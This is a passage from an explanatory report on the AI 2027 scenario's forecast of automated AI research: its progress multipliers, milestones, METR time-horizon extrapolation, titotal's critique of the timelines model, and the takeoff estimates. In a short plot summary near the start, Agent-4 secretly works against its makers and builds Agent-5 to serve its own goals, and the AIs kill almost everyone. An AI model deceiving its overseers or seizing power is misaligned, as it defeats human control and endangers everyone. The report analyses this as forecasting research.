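# AI 2027's forecast of automated AI research and its critics

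## What AI 2027 says about AI doing AI research

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story that runs from mid-2025 into the 2030s. The automation of AI research drives the plot. AI systems take over the programming at a leading AI company, then the rest of the research, and progress becomes so fast that by the end of 2027 they far exceed people at every intellectual task. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit.

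Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on scenario planning. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen came from AI safety research, and Dean worked on chips and security. Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging.

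Work on AI 2027 began in early 2024 with a draft mostly by Lifland, he recalled in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP. The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which were role-playing games about the arrival of advanced AI, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

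Five research supplements accompany the story. They cover computing power, timelines (when AI could do all the coding), takeoff (how fast progress would go after that), the goals AI systems might acquire, and the security of AI companies against theft. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the computing figures went more or less straight into the story, and that the work on AI goals shaped it too. The timelines and takeoff models came later, he said, when moving the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. They served mainly to explain the reasoning behind the forecast, though the takeoff work did affect the spacing of events. An error in the timelines model therefore weakens the published argument for 2027 without removing the original reason for choosing that year, which was Kokotajlo's own estimate.

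### The progress multiplier and the four milestones

The story's pace depends on the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would without. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it by comparing two imagined versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI in its research as normal and one that may not use any AI system from after 2024 to speed up its work. If the second needs five weeks to match what the first does in one, the multiplier is 5.

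Neither imaginary company is allowed to add much computing power, so the multiplier covers only software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computation into capable AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because its feedback is quicker. A company can use a better algorithm in training almost at once, but factories must produce a better chip in quantity before the company can benefit from it.

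Overall progress comes from both more computation and better algorithms, and researchers often combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. For example, in an ordinary year a company might double its training computation and also find algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result. Its effective compute would grow fourfold, which is two doublings. If AI then doubled the speed of software progress, algorithms would supply two doublings a year while added computation still supplied one. The total would be three doublings a year instead of two, so overall progress would be one and a half times as fast.

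That example uses an even split because Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that about half of past progress came from algorithms. With this split, a multiplier of *m* speeds up overall progress by a factor of (*m* + 1)/2. A multiplier of 4 gives 2.5 and a multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which they round to about 2 and about 5.

AI 2027's multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, so an AI that writes code a hundred times faster would produce a multiplier far below 100. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human research. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but only until progress ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. If human researchers would have reached that point after five to ten years, AI researchers would reach it after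 18 to 37 days.

AI 2027 sets four milestones along the way. The superhuman coder (SC) can do the coding for AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times faster. With 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 times as many copies at that speed as it has researchers. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 AI coders, each doing in one hour what would take the best engineer 30 hours. Coding here means carrying out experiments, and an SC can still be mediocre at choosing them. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments.

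Beyond that point, human researchers serve only as a basis for comparison. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best and median human researchers. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap between them is two doublings. The SIAR is then four doublings above the best researcher, so its work is worth 16 times as much. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) meets roughly the same standard in every cognitive task, compared with the best and median members of each profession.

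| Milestone | Date in the story | Multiplier in *Takeoff Forecast* |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The multipliers are judgments, which Kokotajlo and Lifland based partly on surveys of AI researchers.

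### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that the AI Futures Project places three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building enormous data centres and developing Agent-1, a system designed to be good at AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 multiplies the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 1.5. It can code in almost every programming language and solves well-specified problems very quickly, but it does badly at even simple tasks that take many steps, so people have to break the work into smaller pieces for it.

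Later versions of Agent-1 bring the multiplier to 2. Agent-2, which OpenBrain is still training in January 2027, brings it to 3. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, which is designing and implementing experiments. Its research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results, only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Every researcher ends up managing a team of AIs. In February China steals the model, and from then on the fear of losing the lead affects every decision OpenBrain makes about slowing down.

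Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to find two major algorithmic advances. The first lets a model carry its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers instead of written text. These lists hold far more information, but people cannot read them. The second is a repeated training loop in which a model uses a great deal of computation to solve a problem, and a new model is then trained to reach the same answer with less computation. These advances lead to Agent-3, the superhuman coder, in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

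The multiplier at this point is 4, slightly below the 5 in the supplement. It isn't higher, even with such a workforce, because coding is only part of the job. People still have to decide what is worth trying, experiments still take time and chips, and each additional coder adds less than the one before.

OpenBrain then uses Agent-3's coding labour to build training environments for the skills Agent-3 lacks. In these environments, a thousand copies receive a few hundred processors and some research problems, and have to make progress together. By June the multiplier is 10, so OpenBrain makes close to a year of algorithmic progress every month. Some 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write, test and submit code on 6% of the company's computing power, while experiments use another 25%. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute, but the best researchers still can because the AIs have not fully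 acquired their taste and planning ability. Research would slow by half if these researchers all left.

AI 2027's table of milestones puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in August, when the multiplier is 25, but the story introduces it in September as Agent-4. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. The multiplier is now 50, or about a year of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain is now limited by computing power for experiments rather than by labour. How much this would slow research is one of the main disputes about the forecast.

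Agent-5 arrives in November, after Agent-4 has worked out how its own network functions and rewritten much of it as something closer to ordinary code. Agent-5 is the superintelligent AI researcher, and it runs as 400,000 copies. AI 2027 gives no multiplier for it in the story. Artificial superintelligence follows a month later.

AI 2027 has two endings, which split in October 2027, when evidence leaks that Agent-4 is working against its makers and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to stop using Agent-4. OpenBrain shuts it down, rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read, and in April 2028 reaches a superintelligence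 that follows its makers' wishes.

In AI 2027, a large step backwards causes little delay once AI does the research. Even the cautious branch delays superintelligence by only about four months. Agent-4's replacement starts with a multiplier of 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached by then, but two generations later the multiplier is 200.

### Time horizons

All of this depends on the superhuman coder. AI 2027's case for dating it to 2027, published in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), relies on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then sets AI systems the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. *Timelines Forecast* starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an 80%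 time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human, not by how long an AI can work unattended. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the AIs in METR's tests were on average about five times faster than the people. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. A system can manage longer tasks at 50% reliability than at 80%, so two figures for the same model can differ widely for that reason alone.

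The measure was attractive for forecasting because it had grown steadily. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and AI 2027 puts the doubling time since 2024 at about four months. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. In the story, that is enough for a superhuman coder. AI 2027 describes the time horizon actually required as very uncertain. METR's tasks are also tidier than the work inside an AI company, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to estimate the gap between the two separately.

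### The story's date and the authors' forecasts

The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for all this to happen, or close to it, but their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were later. The title has led many readers to miss this difference and think the team expected it all in 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten alongside the scenario, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that the superhuman coder sets off, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team left the story unchanged because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and that of the professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whom the team had asked for an independent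 view, was 2033.

The most likely year can come before the median because the possible dates are lopsided. A technology cannot arrive earlier than today, but it can arrive decades late or never. Here is an invented forecast from the spring of 2025, with numbers chosen so that the median falls in the same year as Lifland's:

| Superhuman coder arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
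| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 13% | 39% |
| 2029 | 9% | 48% |
| 2030 | 7% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | 100% |

In this forecast, no year is more likely than 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. But the cumulative probability is slightly above 25% by the end of 2027 and does not pass 50% until 2030.

In April 2025, AI 2027 did not make it easy to see that its authors' medians differed from the year they considered most likely. The story and its title used 2027, while the medians were in a footnote, a supplement and a blog post. In November 2025, the authors added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword to explain the difference. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized newspapers for exaggerating the change in the forecasts by comparing the old most likely year with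 the new medians. It also acknowledged that the old medians had not been reported very prominently.

The AI 2027 team was also less sure of some parts of the story than others. They based the chapters up to the end of 2026 largely on extending existing trends. For 2027, they thought the progression from AI that mostly does a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they wrote it. Their tabletop exercise begins in April 2027, just after the superhuman coder arrives, because that is the last point in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction", according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. At the launch, Alexander advised reading the whole story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with perhaps a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. A superhuman coder that arrived in 2029 would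 be two years later than in the story but still earlier than Lifland's median forecast.

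## When AI could do all the coding: the timelines model and titotal's critique

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extends METR's time horizon trend until AIs can handle tasks long enough to cover all of a company's coding. The second starts from a research engineering benchmark and adds up the time needed to get from there to real work. They edited the supplement in May and December 2025, and Lifland's medians moved by more than a year, so it matters which version a number comes from.

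### Extending the time horizon trend

In April 2025, the first method started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the horizon to double in 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster growth since 2024.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how far AI's time horizon had to grow. Jurkovic thought tasks that take a person 1.5 months would be enough. Lifland's threshold was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He would have set it at six months for real work, but he raised it for METR's tasks because they leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were often neither top experts nor familiar with the code.

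Ten years of work at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes about 73 months.

Lifland put 45% on this constant pace and another 45% on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. (Jurkovic's figures were 50% and 40%, and both left 10% for growth that slows down.) In their superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for *n* doublings is

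4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. At that point the horizon is infinite. This makes the threshold matter much less than it does with constant doublings:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
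| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as an SC, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. Finally, they accounted for AI's own contribution to research. In Lifland's version, the progress multiplier rises from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 at the SC, so the later doublings take less calendar time. The simulation repeats these steps thousands of times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and Lifland's median arrival date for the SC was August 2027.

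### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland trusted the second method more. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from METR, such as writing scripts to train a model. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could keep the best of many attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person would average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming it would level off at around 2.0, and the curve crossed 1.5 in 2026.

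An AI with that score would still not be an SC, because RE-Bench problems involve little code and come with a scoring program that an AI can consult as it works. The forecasters therefore estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each remaining gap. These are their medians from April 2025:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
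| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The FutureSearch column adds up to about 75 months, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. FutureSearch's forecasters doubted that AIs would soon plan as well as people when feedback is hard to get, and pointed out that an AI inside a company would have to follow the changing aims of dozens of colleagues. After allowing for AI's help with research, this method gave median dates of 2032 for FutureSearch, December 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

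The estimates for all but the first and sixth of these gaps rest almost entirely on judgment. FutureSearch accepted the same list of gaps as Lifland but forecast a date more than three years later than his.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, published a critique almost as long as the supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland soon replied in a comment. They conceded several mistakes but said the critique would not move their median significantly, a claim Lifland later withdrew. The AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December.

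Much of titotal's critique concerned the superexponential curve. Its 45-month limit depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, so the starting horizon hardly matters. If AIs in 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, they would need 36 extra doublings to reach 15 minutes. Yet the formula would take them past 10 years only eight months later than if they had started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

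Lifland replied that it makes no sense to change the starting horizon alone. If doublings become easier as AIs become more capable, then a much weaker AI should also start with much slower doublings. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. This answers the objection about absurdly short starting horizons, but it doesn't justify the choice of 10%, which the April model used as a fixed value. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, Lifland's threshold would be 51 months away, compared with 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. Lifland made the rate uncertain in the May version.

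titotal also found the justification for the curve thin. One argument, in a footnote, even pointed the wrong way. It held that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, so true progress was faster than the release dates suggested. But if older models waited longer for release, they existed earlier than the graph shows, and the progress since then took more time. The authors withdrew the argument. Another was the faster growth since 2024, which titotal thought could be a blip or a one-time change of pace. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expressed low confidence in that trend because it came from only seven leading models.

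In the full reply, Lifland agreed that the recent speedup was weak evidence and that the original case was underdeveloped. He still concluded, based on two conceptual arguments, that 45% had been too low.

### Two arguments for superexponential growth

The first argument begins with an AI that can do at least 80% of the tasks that people can do at every length. Such an AI has an infinite 80% horizon. No finite number of doublings produces an infinite horizon, so if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build this AI, growth in the horizon must at some point become faster than exponential. METR likewise allowed in its paper that a future general AI could technically have an infinite horizon.

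This requires the success rate to stay above 80% no matter how long the task is. Lifland defended the idea with a thought experiment about human coders working 100 times faster. If an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of finishing a task in time, a coder who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has an 87% chance.

Toby Ord had given a reason to expect finite horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR's data fitted a pattern in which an AI has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. If such an AI has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it has a 25% chance on a two-hour task and about 6% on a four-hour one, so its horizon is finite unless the risk falls to zero. Ord changed his mind in 2026, after later analyses indicated that the risk declines as a task goes on, which could allow the success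 rate to level off as tasks get longer.

But Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Zhao then compared repeated runs of the same tasks. For five leading models in METR's first dataset, the results were evidence against a declining risk, though this relied on assumptions that the data cannot verify. The newer dataset gave no clear answer. The behaviour of current AIs therefore gives little support to the idea that success levels off, but this doesn't refute Lifland's argument, which is about far more capable AIs.

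Its greater weakness is that it doesn't establish when growth would accelerate. The horizon could double at a steady rate up to Lifland's 10-year threshold, accelerate sharply only afterwards, and still be infinite at superintelligence. Lifland called this conceivable but expected a gradual acceleration that starts earlier. The April model's superexponential case started it earlier still, at a horizon of 15 minutes. In the May version, only a quarter of the simulations are superexponential from the start, and the chance of superexponential growth rises with the horizon.

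Lifland's second argument supports an earlier bend. Very short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge that differs from task to task, while long ones depend on planning, breaking a problem into parts and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. An AI that has learned these skills for a one-year project may need little more for a two-year project. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration starts at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, and he acknowledged that his formula accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones.

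titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. titotal also asked what would cause the last jumps. On the 10% formula, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, before any speedup from AI research. Computing power, data and staff barely change in that time. Lifland's argument offers a possible cause, a general skill that suddenly becomes good enough, but no measurement of how quickly that would happen.

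The existing data show that doublings differ in difficulty, though not in the pattern Lifland needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This easy stretch was among short tasks, and METR's data provide little evidence about tasks lasting weeks or months, where Lifland expects the next easy stretch.

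The trend is not decisive either. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has since sped up, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's updated doubling times as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. But a single switch to a faster exponential would so far look the same as continuing acceleration, and the faster pace might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), horizon growth halves if growth in computing power halves, although the model assumes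 AI research cannot accelerate itself through software alone. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its current tasks cannot settle the question.

### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the simulation backwards from 2025. By 2022 it had research moving at about 0.6 times its 2024 speed. A value below 1 would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down, whereas Jurkovic estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

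The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the multiplier between 2025 and the SC. The code raised the whole multiplier by a constant percentage for each step of progress. Halfway through the progress from 1.1 to 8.5, this gives the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the constant percentage only to the part above 1, which is AI's contribution. That part grows from 0.1 to 7.5, so its halfway value is the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 0.87, which makes the multiplier 1.87. If the intended version is run backwards, the multiplier approaches 1 and never goes below it.

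The bug made the model count AI's help too early. In the superexponential case with Lifland's threshold, the doublings take 37 months, and speed and cost take four more. If software supplies half of progress, the published code shortens those 41 months to about 21, while the intended formula shortens them to about 27. If every doubling takes the same time, the bug makes the forecast about ten months too short. In the full simulation, fixing the bug moved Lifland's median nine months later.

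Corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, had already made a larger difference. Lifland made them in the May version, which moved his time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The most important correction, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast by itself. The authors also fixed the bug and made a few small improvements of their own, which brought the time-horizon median to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

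After the bug fix, the superexponential curve also fit past time horizons much better, while the exponential curve fit the earliest models less well. Lifland attributed the superexponential curve's good fit largely to luck, since nobody had checked it before publication. The fit therefore adds little to the case for that curve.

### RE-Bench, the graph and six curves

titotal found that the second method's simulation does not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but saturation dates that the forecasters entered by hand. Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the fitted curve's entire 80% range. titotal also objected to the assumed ceiling of 2.0, because a ceiling below 1.5 would mean that AIs never saturate the benchmark.

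The authors replied that forecasters should adjust a fitted curve when they know something it leaves out, and that METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores supported their ceiling. They added a sentence explaining the adjustment. They also basically agreed that the RE-Bench step was pointless, blamed time pressure, and dropped it from the replacement model.

titotal's complaint about publicity concerned a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed a smooth curve running through past models to the SC in 2027. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, not 10%, and the curve did not come from the simulation. Alexander and Kokotajlo had nonetheless shared versions of it with new METR results as modest support for their forecast. The authors apologised, and later found that a coding error had distorted even the simplified curve they had meant to draw.

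They maintained that the mistake had made their case look weaker than it was. The published curve predicted higher horizons for 2025 than the simulation did, so the same results would have looked even better beside a simulated path. This is a fair reply about the speed of progress, but as they acknowledged, the new results provided little evidence about whether growth was superexponential.

titotal's broadest point was that the data permit almost any date. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's results about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other was then at a few months. titotal drew six curves in all, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and endorsed none of them. They reached Lifland's threshold in mid-2026, late 2026, mid-2029, mid-2031, 2035 and never.

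The authors liked this part and said it would have fit on their own blog. Their model put some weight on each of three shapes of growth, but even the slowest reaches Lifland's threshold in about 14 years without any help from AI, so the model gave no weight to a trend that stalls.

### Whether to act on such a model

titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual reasons behind it, or a record of matching data, before anyone based life decisions on it, and thought this one had neither. titotal declined to offer a replacement, on the grounds that another set of yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. The advice was to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid those that would go badly wrong if the forecast failed.

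The authors answered that everyone has to rely on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, they argued, gives up a lot now for a benefit spread over a career, and ignoring AI means assuming that it won't disrupt that career soon. In their full reply, they argued that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone" and compared their work to military war games, which help officers prepare even though they don't predict wars accurately. Publishing the model also let critics find its errors, and the project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for doing so. In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

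Both sides favour plans that work whether advanced AI comes early or late. Lifland objects that "extreme uncertainty" gives no guidance until someone attaches rough probabilities to it. An equal chance of it arriving in each of the next 1,000 years would justify very different plans from a substantial chance of it arriving within five.

The corrections support titotal's criticism of the model's precision, since two outside readers helped to move the median by 27 months without any new evidence about AI. They are weaker evidence that 2027 was implausible. In the first comment, Lifland estimated that someone who rejected inherent superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model should still give an SC more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That chance is high enough to matter to a government or an AI company, but it depends on the rest of the model, including thresholds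 and speedups that the forecasters had largely estimated by judgment.

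## How fast progress would go after that: the takeoff model and the bottleneck objection

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. To defend that pace, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate the human-only time between each milestone and the next, which is how many years the company's researchers would need if they could not use the new AI to speed up their work and computing power stayed fixed. They then divide that estimate by the progress multiplier to get the time with AI's help.

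Lifland explained on AXRP that the division is legitimate because the people and the AIs start from the same stage of research, so the human-only years already include diminishing returns.

### A century of research in a year

The multiplier rises during each gap because the AIs keep improving. Kokotajlo and Lifland make it rise exponentially, by the same percentage for each step of progress. If it goes from *a* to *b*, a gap of *H* human-only years takes

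(*H*/*a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*) years.

Getting from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to the superintelligent one (SIAR) would take 19 years if only humans did the research. A constant multiplier of 25 would shorten that to about nine months, and a multiplier that rose from 25 to 250 along the way would shorten it to three and a half months.

| Gap | Human-only years (80% range) | Multiplier | Years by the formula | Published median |
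|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The supplement describes the multiplier as rising "over time", but the published medians fit better if it rises with progress. If it rose with calendar time, the medians would be 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11 years. The first row differs slightly because Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR, in which case the gap takes no time. That possibility lowers the overall median to about 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 years with AI.

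The three medians add up to 118 years of human research, done in about ten months. In the full simulation, this takes a little longer. If the SC arrives in March 2027, the simulation's median date for ASI is April 2028, four months later than in the story.

The 80% range for that date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The simulation varies only the human-only years and treats the multipliers as known, so the range leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers. The supplement seems to contain a misprint. It gives 56 years as the upper end for the second gap, but 380 human-only years would take about six calendar years, and its table of dates has the SIAR arriving by 2034 at that end of the range.

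FutureSearch's forecasters expected a slower takeoff. Their median was 0.55 years for the first gap, from four forecasters, and one year for the second, from three. Yet they thought people would need only 11.5 years to cross the second gap, not 19. Their medians imply that AI would speed up research about 12-fold in that period, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's imply more than 60-fold. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about how much AI would help.

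### How long people would need

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what an SC might still lack. It might need only new training environments for the missing skills, which people could build in about two years. Training in those environments might take more computation than the company has, and developing better algorithms to make up the difference would take about five years. Or the SC might have a deeper limitation, such as needing too much data to learn, and they guessed about five years for that too. They reasoned that AI researchers had overcome many similar barriers in the previous decade.

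The 19 years come from a formula for diminishing returns, in which each doubling of all the research done so far improves the AIs' work by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the field has accumulated ten years of research, at its 2025 size, when an AI first matches the company's median researcher. Reaching the SAR takes another five years, which raises the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. By definition, the step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large on a logarithmic scale. The total must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to 33.75, which takes 18.75 years.

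If the step from median researcher to SAR took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years. It would give 2.3 years for a one-year step and almost 400 for a 25-year step. Repeating the calculation for the last gap requires another guess about the size of the step, which extends the range to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that figure was probably too high. Lifland called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

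The formula also implies high returns to research. Going from 10 to 15 years is about 0.6 of a doubling in total effort, and Kokotajlo and Lifland credit it with a fivefold gain in output, or 2.3 doublings. Output therefore doubles about four times for each doubling of effort. If this ratio is above one, progress speeds up as AIs take over the work. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model inspired this part of theirs, first estimated the ratio at two and later at 1.2.

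They attribute the difference to what Davidson measured, which was mostly how much less computation new algorithms need to match an old result. That measure misses abilities that the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of computation. The objection is reasonable, but nobody has measured those gains well, so it doesn't establish that the right number is four.

### Where the multipliers come from

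Because coding is only part of AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland based the SC's multiplier on how fast, cheap coding would help a company use its computing power better:

- A team that no longer spends days writing code can use all the company's chips at once, then hand them to the next team (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Researchers can redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2).
- AIs can catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2).
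- Each experiment can test more things (1.1 to 1.5).
- Copies of one AI share blind spots, which slows research slightly (0.8 to 1).

Together these give 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5.

Extending the same list to the SAR gave a multiplier of 417. They decided this "feels too high" and set it aside, which is awkward for the SC's multiplier, since that has no other source. For the SAR they turned to surveys, all of them small or informal:

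| Who answered | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | How much faster would your research go with ten times the computing power? | 1.2 to 2 times |
| 6 AI safety researchers | The same, and how fast would it go with a tenth? | 1.18 times; 0.6 times |
| 8 current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, friends of the authors | How much faster would your company's research go if everyone matched its best researcher rather than its median one? | 6.25 times; 3.25 from research taste alone |
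| 5 current or former staff of leading AI companies | How fast would AI progress be with 30 copies of each employee, working 30 times faster? | About 5 times (1.5 to 20) |

One estimate begins with staff who work 30 times faster and so have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. The safety researchers thought they would keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose research needs more computation, and then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the computing power. They put the result at 22%, though their formula gives 26%. Keeping 22% of a thirtyfold speedup leaves a speedup of about 7. They multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and by about a half for lost diversity. The final multiplier was 26.

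The other estimate starts from the fivefold speedup in the last survey. "Takeoff Forecast" doubles that figure, because half of ordinary progress comes from added computation, then multiplies the result by 2.5 for quality. That gives 24, and the paper uses 25.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, since both estimates use the same factor of 2.5, derived from eight people. The first estimate also depends heavily on the 40% figure. If a tenfold cut in computing power left researchers with 20% of their speed instead of 40%, the multiplier would be about 10.

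For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland squared the 3.25 for research taste, rounded the result to 10 and multiplied 25 by it to get 250. They used their judgment to choose the ASI's 2,000, which is eight times as high.

### Whether one slow step holds up everything

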